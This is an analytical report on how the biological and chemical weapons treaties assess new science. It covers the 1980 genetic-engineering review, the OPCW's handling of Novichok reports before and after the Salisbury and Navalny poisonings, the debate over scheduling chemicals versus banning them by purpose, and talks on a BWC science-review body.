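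The conflict of interest therefore lay with the government, and choosing honest individuals would not have removed it. The other two governments had a milder conflict. All three had sponsored the treaty, and American and Soviet negotiators had removed the on-site verification that Britain originally proposed. If the review had found that new science made biological weapons more attractive, it would have raised the awkward question of how to detect violations. But these governments also employed many of the people who best understood what weapons developers look for. Excluding those experts would have made the review more independent but probably less well informed.

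Joint authorship may also have softened the wording. Three rival governments can sign a mild finding more easily than an alarming one, and each could presumably block a sentence it disliked. Britain changed its position in 1986, by which time the three governments were writing separately, which fits this explanation. But British officials may simply have learned from six more years of research, and without the drafts of the 1980 paper it is difficult to say how much each factor contributed. Separate papers at least let readers see where the governments disagreed, although any government could still submit a misleading one.

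### Whether a better judgement was available

Most of the 1980 paper's technical claims have a fairly good defence, though it does not cover the gap on toxins. The experts had to work with what was then known. Genetic engineering was less than ten years old, the treaty had no inspectors, and the first senior scientist from the Soviet programme did not defect until 1989. The experts also called a military advantage from modified agents "unlikely" rather than impossible.

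It works less well for the claim about motive. The American government already knew what weapons designers wanted, because its own programme, closed about a decade earlier, had used conventional breeding to look for more virulent, hardier and antibiotic-resistant strains. A technique that might produce the same qualities was bound to interest any weapons programme that still existed. Leitenberg notes that virtually every direction of the later Soviet research followed something already visible in the American work.

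Zilinskas describes a 1977 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which two retired Soviet generals alleged that the United States had long been researching "genetic weapons". True or not, the allegation suggested that people close to the Soviet military took such weapons seriously. Zilinskas doubts that American readers grasped this at the time.

Sweden came closer to the truth, presumably from the same published science. It mentioned improving an agent's ability to survive, which was one of the Soviet programme's aims. But its phrase "it cannot be excluded" gave no probability or date, and would have been just as defensible if no state had ever tried to make such a weapon. Sweden's paper is good evidence that the three governments could have avoided false reassurance in 1980, but not that anyone outside the Soviet Union could have predicted the programme.

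The three governments could have kept their technical doubts and left out the prediction about motives. They could have written that modifying known agents was feasible, that creating new ones looked very difficult, and that without inspections they could not tell whether any state was attempting either. All of this was available from open sources, although the Soviet government might have refused to sign the statement about inspections.

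While delegates were meeting, reports that anthrax had broken out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979 gave them another reason for caution. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon* reported that American officials saw "disturbing indications" of a treaty violation and had raised the matter with the Soviet Union at the Geneva conference. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Moscow replied on 20 March that the outbreak had natural causes. In April a British minister told Parliament that some features of the reports "remain puzzling" (Hansard, 1980). Zilinskas writes that the real cause was an accident at a military production plant, which released anthrax spores into the wind.

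Anthrax is an old biological agent, so the outbreak did not contradict the joint paper's claims about genetic engineering. But it raised the possibility that one of the three governments behind the paper was already making illegal weapons, in which case the prediction about "new motives" was of little use. The day after Moscow's reply, delegates adopted the Final Declaration, which arranged for the UN to periodically circulate any information on new science that governments chose to provide.

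## The nerve agents that reviewers lacked the evidence to assess

The experts who reviewed genetic engineering in 1980 made a reassuring forecast that they could not support. Three decades later, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board was more careful when it considered reports of Novichoks, a secret family of Soviet nerve agents. It wrote that it had too little information to judge them. This was accurate, but the case counts as a miss because the danger proved real. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman later died from it.

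### Mirzayanov's disclosures

Nerve agents disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles and can stop a victim's breathing. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in a programme that the British government dates to the 1970s. Published accounts described them as more toxic than the nerve agents in Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled of the treaty's three lists.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, made it public in September 1992, the year negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. His job had included collecting environmental samples outside the sites where colleagues tested the agents. According to *A book review* (2010), on his blog, he spoke up mainly out of concern for the environment and for Russians unknowingly living with toxic chemicals at levels far above the accepted limits.

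The chemical formulas took much longer to appear. According to a Russian Defence Ministry account reported by the state news agency TASS, an American study from 1995 mentioned the name but contained almost no data. An American handbook printed formulas in 2007, and Mirzayanov included six in a memoir the following year. The ministry has an interest in showing that many people could have known the formulas, but the publication dates are easy to check. The treaty's schedules, which took effect in 1997, did not list Novichoks.

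### The Board's search for evidence

The OPCW board discussed the published claims in April 2011, while preparing for the 2013 Review Conference. Its usual sources gave it no formal access to secret government files. In October 2012 the board wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" to make a technical assessment. It had found no peer-reviewed papers that verified the existence or properties of the new agents.

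Stefan Mogl, who chaired the Board, repeated this in remarks that the OPCW circulated in March 2013. Some observers had proposed reviewing or amending the schedules, but the Board did not recommend either. Mogl pointed out that the general purpose criterion already covered any chemical that someone might use as a weapon.

The Board summarised what Mirzayanov had reported. The chemicals were said to be highly toxic, they had no recorded industrial use, and some fell outside the schedules. If this was true, they were obvious candidates for control.

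The rest of the open literature was confusing. Kelle, who was a policy officer at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, describes it in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Books and articles on chemical weapons printed formulas without experimental results, and they disagreed about which chemicals were Novichoks. Soviet journals and patents from the late 1960s and early 1970s did report experiments on some of the chemicals, but they never connected them with weapons and said little about their uses beyond a few mentions of pesticides. In the late 2000s, writers outside Russia began to call these chemicals Novichoks too, again without evidence. This literature therefore gave the Board no experimental data on any chemical with a proven link to weapons.

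The number of candidates also varied widely between sources. A Russian government paper that the OPCW circulated in 2018 counted around sixty compounds in one American handbook, ten times the number of formulas in Mirzayanov's book. Secrecy is the most likely reason. Outside authors had no sample to compare with a formula, so an error could pass from one book to the next.

Mirzayanov's account turned out to be reliable. The Salisbury agent belongs to one of two chemical families he had described. But in 2012, a reader with only the published literature could not have known which of the competing accounts to believe.

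### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia fell ill in Salisbury after lunch. Their symptoms were consistent with a nerve agent or an opiate overdose. Cooke reports in *Vladimir Putin ordered Skripal novichok poisonings in show of 'Russian power'* that paramedics gave Skripal an anti-opioid drug, which had no effect. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also became ill. CFJC Today reports that all three survived.

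Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either because it had lost control of its materials or because it had planned the attack. Russia called the accusation unfounded. At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples from the patients and the surroundings. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) reports that two approved laboratories confirmed that all three patients had been exposed to a toxic chemical. The results matched the chemical that Britain had identified. Kelle notes that the OPCW never called it a Novichok in its report.

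In May the Director-General asked the Board for advice on new nerve agents and asked member states to send relevant information by the end of the month. He wrote in the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018) that the structure of the Salisbury agent had appeared in open literature but that no state had ever declared the agent. He told the Board to take guidance from its 2011 discussion, so it had considered roughly the right subject seven years earlier.

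On 30 June, three days before the Board issued its answer, Dawn Sturgess and her partner Charlie Rowley collapsed in Amesbury, a town near Salisbury. They had found a discarded perfume bottle containing the nerve agent, and Sturgess had sprayed some on her wrist. She died on 8 July, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Statement regarding the Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report*. Rowley survived. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have ordered the attack on Skripal (Holden, 2025, *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says*). Moscow denies any role in the attack.

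### Governments that knew more

Russia was best placed to know about the agents, because the Soviet programme had operated on its territory. In 2018, Britain accused it of failing for many years to declare development work dating from the 1970s. If the accusation is correct, Russia had a strong reason to keep quiet, since a declaration would have revealed a violation and exposed the weapons to inspection and destruction.

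The evidence about the United States is less direct. Moon of Alabama (2011), a political blog, reproduced a leaked State Department cable to American delegates at the Australia Group, where governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. If anyone raised Mirzayanov's book, the delegates were to report the conversation, "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" and quietly discourage discussion by suggesting that it was "best left to experts in capitals". The cable ends with the name of Hillary Clinton, who became Secretary of State in 2009, so officials wrote it shortly before or around the time of the Board's 2011 discussion.

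A blog is a weak source. The cable indicates that officials took the book seriously and did not want other governments to discuss it, but it does not prove that Washington had technical data. Russia went further in its 2018 paper, claiming that an American reference database had held data for identifying the Salisbury agent since 1998. If so, someone had examined a sample two decades before the attack. Russia was defending itself against an accusation of attempted murder and wanted to show that other countries could have made the agent, so its claim needs independent support. Two weeks later, the Director-General asked the Board to check whether the database held data on any of the suspected chemicals.

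British scientists had a preliminary identification of the agent within about a week of the attack. They may already have had reference data on Novichoks, or worked out the structure from the sample with help from published formulas. Britain did hold relevant intelligence that it had not made public. In April 2018 its National Security Adviser wrote to the head of NATO that Russian intelligence had been interested in the Skripals since at least 2013, according to DW's *UK* (2018). That information would not have helped the Board with the chemistry.

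The instructions in the American cable include no reason for avoiding the subject. Officials may have feared that any comment would confirm which published formulas were correct, or wanted to protect an intelligence source, but neither motive is established. Whatever the reason, the Board lacked information partly because of decisions by the governments it advised. Some members came from defence laboratories and may have known more than they were free to write.

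### No danger, no evidence and no way to tell

Reviewers can easily confuse three statements, especially when they have to summarise a subject in a sentence or two. "There is no danger" is a claim about the world. "There is no evidence of danger" is the result of a search, and it is reassuring only if the search would probably have found the danger. "We cannot tell" means that the available evidence does not settle the question.

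In its 2012 report, the Board concluded that the drug industry's growing databases of biologically active chemicals did not pose a proportionally higher risk than the smaller databases of the past, which in effect meant there was no new danger. It called fears about the acute toxicity of nanoparticles "unconfirmed", which suggests that someone had looked and found nothing. Mogl later explained that "too little is known today", so it would have been more accurate to say that nobody could tell. Members wrote plainly that they could not make a judgment about Novichoks.

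Peer-reviewed journals would have contained almost nothing about the Novichok programme whether or not it existed, so the lack of papers was very weak evidence either way. If the programme was real, its managers would have kept the results out of journals, and if Mirzayanov had made it up, there would have been no results to publish. Because the Board required peer-reviewed evidence, it was bound to have the most difficulty assessing the best-hidden programmes.

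The Board proposed no request to governments, no later review and no preparations for Novichoks, but it did propose ways to address other gaps in its knowledge. It asked for the toxicity of nanoparticles to remain under periodic review. It planned to use a temporary working group to find out whether biological processes could make the ingredients of chemical weapons. It was still waiting for technical details of specific incapacitating chemicals when it advised collecting reference data on such chemicals.

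Mogl did advise delegates to prepare for cases in which someone had used a toxic chemical but inspectors could find no scheduled chemicals, and he warned against limiting the OPCW's reference library to scheduled chemicals. Following this advice would have helped with any unlisted agent. But an official who read only the passages on Novichoks would have found no action to take, just as if the Board had written that the agents posed no danger.

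In July 2018 the Board recommended preparing for the suspected chemicals even though it had found almost no technical information on them, and particularly little on their toxicity. It advised the OPCW to obtain reference data, learn to detect the chemicals in the field, and give inspectors suitable protection, training and medical treatments. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) lists these recommendations, along with advice to consider changing the schedules, which member states later did. The published science had barely improved since 2012, but an attack had removed most of the doubt that such weapons existed.

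### A rule for acting without proof

A simple rule can help in such cases. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the danger (*p*) multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid (*L*) exceeds the cost of acting (*C*). This means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*, the break-even probability. *L* includes only the harm that the action would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm.

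Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would cost €2 million to collect reference data on the reported agents, train inspectors and write guidance for doctors. If the agents are real, these preparations would avoid an average of €50 million in harm, after allowing for the chance that the agents are never used. The preparations break even if the chance that the agents are real is 2/50, or 4%. A Board member who thinks that chance is 10% should expect the preparations to avoid €5 million in harm, which is more than they cost.

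Another member says she cannot tell, and that the probability might be anything from 5% to 40%. The expected harm avoided is then between €2.5 million and €20 million. She should support the preparations, because they are worth their cost even at 5%. Her uncertainty would affect the decision only if she thought the probability could be below 4%.

A literature search that found nothing should barely change a member's estimate of the probability that the agents were real. Suppose that a search would find nothing 95% of the time if they were real, and always if they were not. The member who started at 10% should then lower her estimate only to about 9.5%.

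A sceptic who puts the probability that the agents are real at 3% would not pay for the preparations, because they would avoid only €1.5 million in expected harm. But suppose a confidential request to governments costs €20,000. If the agents are real, there is a one-in-five chance that a government will confirm it, and no government will confirm it falsely. The overall chance of a confirmation is then 0.6%. A confirmation would lead the OPCW to make preparations with a net benefit of €48 million, so the request is worth an expected €288,000 and even the sceptic should make it.

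The rule provides no way to estimate the probability, and someone who imagines a large enough loss can use it to justify almost any precaution. The Board also hears about many possible dangers. If preparing for fifty of them cost €2 million each, the total would be €100 million, and the OPCW would have to start with the preparations that offered the most benefit for their cost.

In the real case, listing the chemicals was at least unlikely to place much burden on industry. The Board knew of no industrial use for them in 2012, and in 2019 OPCW staff still expected little effect on companies' declarations.

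It is easy to exaggerate how much harm a longer list of chemicals or better preparation would have prevented. According to Cooke, the inquiry called the attack a "public demonstration of Russian power". The treaty already banned the attack, so a longer list would probably not have deterred a government willing to order it. It is also unclear whether better preparation would have saved Sturgess. Bevan Brittan's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry final report published* reports that possible confusion between nerve agent and opiate poisoning made no difference to her treatment or Rowley's, although first responders now receive additional guidance on it. Preparation would probably have been more useful to inspectors and rescue workers, or to a country without Britain's laboratories.

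### The case for caution

The Board had good reason not to endorse Mirzayanov's account, because it could not verify it independently. False stories about weapons programmes circulate, and American agencies had once fed one to Soviet intelligence. In 2019, after the Salisbury poisoning, the Board found that new papers on Novichoks still generally lacked experimental results, and that some of their conclusions seemed inconsistent with what was known about the agent used there.

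This supports the decision not to recommend particular chemicals for the schedules in 2013. Member states might have listed the wrong chemicals, and a government hiding a programme would probably not have declared its agents. But it does not explain why the Board failed to recommend asking governments what they knew. The Board could have recommended this without knowing the correct formula, and laboratories can prepare to identify several candidates at once.

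Credibility was another concern, because the Board has little power beyond its reputation. If it had accepted a whistleblower's account that later proved false, governments might have ignored its next warning. It would also have implied that Russia had hidden a weapons programme, a political charge that its members had no mandate to investigate. The Board could still have written, without accusing anyone, that it could not verify the reports, that some of the chemicals would fall outside the schedules if the reports were true, and that member states should send any relevant information in confidence.

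It is hard to know how much the Board's restraint helped its reputation. The Director-General asked the Board for advice within two months of the Salisbury attack, which suggests that he still trusted its judgement, but advising him on such questions was its job.

Publicising weapon designs was risky even though the formulas were already in print, because the books disagreed and a would-be poisoner could have learned from an official document which chemicals were correct. But doctors and rescue workers cannot prepare for a poison they know nothing about. After the attacks, Britain and the United States published guidance for emergency responders, so their governments evidently thought they could release some practical advice safely.

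More sensitive information can go through restricted channels. In 2018 the Board urged member states to share what they knew in a way that minimised the risk of spreading weapons knowledge. The OPCW had already used such a channel that April, when it published a short summary of its Salisbury findings and gave the Executive Council the full classified report, according to Arms Control Law.

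## Listing named substances or prohibiting by purpose

The nerve agent that poisoned five people in Salisbury and Amesbury in 2018 was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, called schedules. Using it still broke the treaty, because the general purpose criterion defines chemical weapons by their intended use, whether or not the chemical is listed. The schedules determine which chemicals members must routinely declare and inspectors routinely check. An unlisted poison can therefore be illegal as a weapon without being subject to routine inspection.

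### A ban on purposes and a list for inspectors

The general purpose criterion in Article II of the convention bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, so it also covers newly invented poisons.

Chlorine shows why purpose matters. *Chemical Weapons* (2019), a POSTnote briefing for the British Parliament, points out that waterworks use chlorine to treat water but that it can also choke people. Chlorine is not in any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon when its owner means to hurt people with it. The same test applies to the ingredients of a poison.

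The schedules sort chemicals mainly by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as nerve agents and blister agents, and it mostly lists chemicals from past weapons programmes. Schedule 2 chemicals have peaceful uses, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, for products such as paint thinners and lubricants.

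Inspectors could not work from the general purpose criterion alone. Up to August 2025, the OPCW had averaged about 170 industrial inspections a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 sites handled chemicals toxic enough to be used as weapons. If inspectors chose among them at random, they would visit each site about once every 118 years on average. If a list narrowed the choice to 2,000 sites, they would visit each one about once every 12 years.

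Members must also declare large plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals. But a laboratory that makes a small amount of an unlisted poison is far below the size that must be declared, so routine checks can easily miss its work.

Listing a chemical adds less than Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) suggests. The article describes listing as obliging members to declare and destroy the chemical, but they already had to declare and destroy any chemical weapon, listed or not. This is why Britain could accuse Russia in 2018 of hiding a programme to develop unlisted agents.

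The main change is for people with a legitimate reason to hold the chemical, such as defence scientists testing protective suits. Their government must now declare their facilities and open them to inspection. A secret programme also becomes harder to excuse, because failing to declare a facility that makes a Schedule 1 chemical is normally a violation in itself, and inspectors do not have to prove what the owner intended.

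### The Salisbury agent and its unlisted relative

After the Salisbury attack, members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, the first change to any of the schedules since 1997. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022) associates three of them with Novichoks. One of the new entries covers a family of chemicals that includes the agent used in Salisbury.

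On 20 August 2020, less than eleven weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Russia. He was flown to Berlin for treatment, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. On 6 September an OPCW team watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples, which the organisation then sent to two approved laboratories.

Both laboratories' results showed exposure to a chemical that, like nerve agents, blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) states that the traces resembled chemicals in two of the new entries. The chemical itself was not on the schedules, and it had not been on them before the June amendment either, because the amendment only added entries.

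| Test | Salisbury agent, March 2018 | Agent used on Navalny, August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules before 7 June 2020 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Schedules from 7 June 2020 | Listed, as part of a new family | Not listed, but similar to chemicals in two new entries |
| General purpose criterion | Banned as a weapon | Banned as a weapon |

By August 2020 members had corrected the omission that Salisbury exposed, but the correction did not reach a close relative of the same agent.

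There is no public evidence that the attackers chose the second agent because it was unlisted. They may have used what was available. Its absence from the schedules gave them no legal defence, and the laboratories still detected it, because the OPCW can investigate an unlisted chemical when a member asks for technical assistance. The omission did weaken routine checks before the attack.

The general purpose criterion is also easier to apply after an attack than before one. Poisoning a politician is clearly not a permitted purpose, so investigators only have to establish who did it. Before an attack, inspectors who found a chemical in a laboratory would have to infer its purpose, and the scientists there might have a plausible explanation for it.

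Establishing responsibility was difficult. Russia first proposed an OPCW visit to help clarify what had happened. The OPCW had a team ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members used a formal treaty procedure to put four questions to Russia. According to Kelle, Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their concerns, and accused four European governments of misusing the treaty for political ends. The following month, 55 members repeated the request, but none demanded a challenge inspection.

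### A toxin outside the schedules

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) calls poisoning "highly likely" to have caused his death. It does not include the laboratory data. Russia denies the allegation.

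Epibatidine is not on the schedules either. Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026) reports that Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that the toxin was outside the organisation's mandate. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW laboratory, answered that any toxic chemical can fall under the convention. If Tarabrin's argument depended on the schedules, the text of Article II supports Blum. Still, a published list makes it easier for a government to suggest that unlisted chemicals are outside the OPCW's mandate.

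Epibatidine is also a difficult case for a purpose test. Scientists once hoped to turn it into a painkiller, but found it too toxic. A laboratory holding a small amount could claim to be doing medical research, and without documents or witnesses an inspector might struggle to disprove this.

Quantity is usually a helpful clue to a chemical's purpose, because testing gas masks doesn't require tonnes of nerve agent. The criterion's quantity test works best for the large stocks that armies used to build, and gives inspectors little help with a poison meant for one person. Blum thought epibatidine too difficult and expensive to make for use on a battlefield, but pointed out that cost hardly matters when an assassin needs so little.

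The five governments alleged that Russia had broken both the chemical and the biological treaty, since both cover toxins, but they took the matter only to the OPCW. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) attributes this to the biological treaty's lack of a verification system. A complaint to the UN Security Council is unlikely to work against a permanent member such as Russia.

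The biological treaty relies entirely on a general purpose criterion, so it gives some idea of what such a rule can do by itself. It covers epibatidine whether a frog or a laboratory made it, but provides no organisation to investigate violations. The chemical treaty lists a few toxins, including ricin, but the Lieber Institute notes that its routine declarations and inspections do not cover most toxins. The advantage of going to the OPCW was therefore its investigators and laboratories. Adding a list to the biological treaty would not fix it unless members also created a body to use the list.

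Governments can also act on their own judgement of purpose. ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions on nine Russian people and organisations in July 2026 for developing chemical weapons. Sanctions are quicker than an international investigation, but they depend on one government's assessment, which other treaty members do not have to accept.

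### The case for and against lists

Lists are valuable because they let people check facts instead of arguing about motives. A company can find out in advance whether it has to declare a chemical. An inspector can take a sample to identify what is in a tank, then check whether the government declared it. Two governments can agree on the result even if they distrust each other.

Listing also leads to practical preparations. After the 2020 amendment, the OPCW added some of the newly listed chemicals to its handbook and reference data on them to its database. It had no equivalent reason to do this for every toxic chemical the general purpose criterion might cover.

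However, a list depends on its compilers' knowledge and their willingness to change it, and members did not alter the schedules for 23 years. Even a diligent committee could not complete the list. At the Scientific Advisory Board's June 2022 session, Jonathan Forman, a chemist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, pointed out that the number of possible chemicals is infinite and that every chemical is hazardous at some concentration. There is therefore no obvious point at which to stop adding chemicals.

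A weapons maker can also use a public list to see which chemicals attract inspections, then look for a related chemical just outside the listed group to avoid attention. Worse, the list may reveal which chemicals governments consider effective weapons. Members often raised this concern in 2018 and 2019, when they discussed the Board's advice on new nerve agents and the proposed amendments.

Because the general purpose criterion doesn't list substances, it gives no hints and leaves no gaps. It applied to the Salisbury agent decades before governments agreed how to describe the agent. Its weakness is that intention is difficult to observe.

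Without the general purpose criterion, every new poison would be legal until the treaty's members added it to the schedules. The schedules are still useful because they give inspectors much of their guidance on where to go. The two rules work reasonably well together as long as officials do not mistake the schedules for the whole ban. To reduce that risk, Kelle proposed that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states.

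### Families as a compromise

A list can cover many more chemicals than anyone could name one at a time by describing what a group of molecules has in common and allowing other parts to vary. If a description leaves four parts of a molecule open and permits 100 options for each, it covers 100 million combinations, most of which nobody has ever made.

The drafters of the 2020 amendment disagreed about how wide such families should be. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two that, according to Kelle's report, together contain about 300 billion possible chemicals, even without counting some kinds of variation. Russia's final proposals for the same two groups covered seven chemicals. Members adopted both sets of proposals, apart from one Russian group that did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

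Listing a broad family of chemicals makes it harder to evade the schedules by slightly changing a molecule. It can also reveal less than a short list of specific chemicals. The examples in the American, Canadian and Dutch proposal had never appeared in the open literature as Novichoks, so the proposal could cover a dangerous agent without identifying it. But the final text also includes Russia's examples, so it names more chemicals than that proposal did.

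Russia objected that some chemicals in the broad families might not be very toxic. Russia and some academic researchers also argued that two families might not be enough. Both criticisms can be correct, because a family may be wider than necessary and still exclude a closely related chemical that is dangerous.

The 2020 poisoning of Navalny supports the second criticism. His samples contained traces resembling chemicals in two entries, one covering a broad family and the other a single chemical. If members had listed a family of related chemicals instead of that single one, they might have covered the agent used on Navalny. In June 2022 Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, urged the Scientific Advisory Board to consider broader coverage of this kind.

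According to the OPCW record, participants in the discussion that followed noted that the existing families might already be too large, because approved laboratories would have to deal with far more chemicals. A laboratory cannot hold reference data on 300 billion substances. It would have to prepare for the family members that seem most likely to be used, which brings back some of the guesswork that listing by family was supposed to remove.

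How broad a chemical family should be also depends on what else it includes. The Novichok entries were unlikely to burden industry, but these nerve agents belong to a much larger class, the organophosphates, which also includes many pesticides. Listing the whole class would overwhelm inspectors with declarations from ordinary pesticide makers.

A broad description can cover things its drafters did not have in mind. Some of the chemicals in the 2018 and 2019 proposals had been in Schedule 2 since the treaty took effect because they happened to fit a family listed there, so they were already subject to some routine controls, although less strict ones than Schedule 1 imposes.

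Chemical families are harder to use than lists of names, especially for non-chemists. A customs officer may see only a trade name on a drum, and the same chemical can have several names and registry numbers. Costanzi's group was developing software to tell officers whether a chemical belongs to a controlled family. Kelle thought such tools could help, but pointed out that members had not settled how to evaluate and approve them.

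### Checking purpose before an attack

Listing wider families of chemicals still leaves some poisons unlisted, so inspectors and suppliers also need better ways to judge purpose, such as checking the buyer. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reports that the OPCW has published guidance to help chemical companies check their customers and recognise suspicious transactions. A supplier can notice when an order doesn't fit the customer's stated business, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule.

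Another approach is to invite outsiders to visit. Kelle suggested considering voluntary visits like one in 2018 to a public health laboratory in Georgia, which Russia had accused of violating the biological treaty. Visitors can examine records and talk to staff, which can reassure other governments about an unlisted chemical. But a host government with something to hide can refuse the visit.

Forman described methods that use computer predictions to identify an unknown chemical without a reference sample. These methods could make laboratories less dependent on lists, but they would not show why someone made the chemical.

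Customer checks are probably most useful against small groups that have to buy their materials. A state weapons laboratory may be able to make its own materials or get them from a government supplier, which has little reason to report the order.

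## Review intervals and the delay before states act

However well a treaty defines a weapon, its members can respond to a new one only after someone has noticed it and governments have agreed what to do. Both treaties have usually had a full review of science every five years. Governments took a little over two years to change the schedules after the Salisbury attack, but 19 years to settle a dispute about chemicals that act on the brain.

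### Where the five years came from

The biological treaty's negotiators probably borrowed the five-year interval in Article XII from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which provided for a review after five years. The article does not connect the interval with the speed of research, and the negotiators finished their text in 1971, before the experiments that began genetic engineering. Members later chose to keep reviewing the treaty roughly every five years. The longest gap between reviews, from March 1980 to September 1986, lasted six and a half years.

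The science review follows the Review Conference's five-year calendar, although a laboratory technique can go from first publication to routine use within one cycle. Five years is a reasonable interval for most of the conference's work. Delegates go through the treaty article by article, and subjects such as national laws or help for victims change slowly. More frequent conferences would also be hard on small states. At talks in August 2026, CBW Events found that a number of delegations had only one person available most of the time.

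The treaties differ in what happens between review conferences. The chemical treaty has a Scientific Advisory Board and an annual conference to consider new science. From 2003 the members of the biological treaty also met every year, but on topics they had fixed in advance. For 2008 they chose laboratory safety and security, and the education and oversight of scientists. After the 2016 conference they added yearly expert meetings on new science, but they still had no standing panel to follow a subject from one year to the next. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) covers a meeting of only two days, 31 July and 2 August.

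Britain had asked for more than this in 2001. Its paper for that year's Review Conference, dated 26 October, had 29 pages and covered 23 subjects, from gene therapy to the use of pathogens against drug crops. In the conclusion, quoted in the University of Bradford lecture, British officials wondered "whether it is prudent to maintain a five year gap between such assessments". They cited the accelerating pace of research and suggested that members set up a way to review science together more often. The conference broke off in December, and members did not set up such a review.

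### Designing a biological science body

In 2022, 21 years after the British paper, the Ninth Review Conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism for reviewing science. This committed members only to negotiate over one. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later recalled that delegates had come close to creating the mechanism at the conference.

Meanwhile the old method was producing little. Between the 2016 and 2022 conferences, only twelve of the Biological Weapons Convention's 189 members submitted working papers on science or science advice, as did the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025).

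The 2022 conference gave the job to a Working Group open to every member, with 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. It urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but the group did not. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated that October, the chair proposed a body with three parts:

- A review group, to which each member state could send one scientist, would meet for four days a year and make a general assessment.
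- A reporting committee of up to 25 experts, drawn from the review group, would meet twice a year for three days and write findings and recommendations.
- Temporary working groups of no more than 15 people, including outsiders, would study narrow subjects in depth.

Three new staff would support all this, joining the four who already work in the Implementation Support Unit.

The committee closely resembles the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW has no equivalent of the review group, which delegates added so that every country could take part. Scientists had already tried out this design in Trieste. The group could be unwieldy. If all 189 members sent an expert, four six-hour days would give each one less than eight minutes to speak. The committee or temporary working groups would therefore do the substantive work.

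The chair's timetable was also fairly slow for an annual one. The review group would normally meet within 90 days of the members' annual meeting in December, and the committee would report to the members the following December. Governments could wait nine months for a formal report on a danger the group had discussed in March.

CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) explains a separate problem with setting up the body. In February 2026 delegates became more receptive to a plan in which the body's chair would compile a list of committee members for the Review Conference to approve. But only a Review Conference can create the body, so there would be no chair to compile the first list. A one-off arrangement would solve this. The Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned in August that any decision the 2027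 conference could not carry out immediately might have to wait for the one in 2032.

### Annual reports or one every five years

Delegates argued on 18 August 2026 about how often the new body should report, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript. Several had just accepted a paragraph that sent the body's annual reports to the Review Conference, apparently without noticing what they had agreed to. Britain objected that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama thought five years was too long to wait when science was changing, and Singapore wanted timely reports every year.

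Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference and that nobody had amended it. That is a fair description, but the article does not forbid members to study science in other years. They had been holding annual expert meetings on science without an amendment.

The next day a small group chaired by Pakistan found a compromise. The review group would report to member states every year, and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Delegates provisionally agreed to this, and a day later to a paragraph allowing temporary working groups "for a specific time". Britain, Panama and Singapore got the annual reports they wanted, and Russia kept a formal role for the conference. The compromise does not settle what governments may do with an annual report.

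### Consensus and the remaining disputes

The Working Group can adopt its report only by consensus, and the 2027 Review Conference, which would receive the report next, also decides by consensus. This rule helps in a treaty with no inspectorate, because governments are more likely to listen to a body they all accepted. But it also lets one government hold up a body that nearly all the others want. According to CBW Events, the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

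Delegates mark text green when they have formally agreed to it and yellow when they have agreed only in informal talks. By the end of the August session, 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow. This percentage measures the amount of text, not how hard it is to agree on, so it can overstate progress. All agreement is also provisional, and if the whole report fails, no government has to stand by any paragraph. On the first day of the session, delegations refused to confirm several yellow paragraphs.

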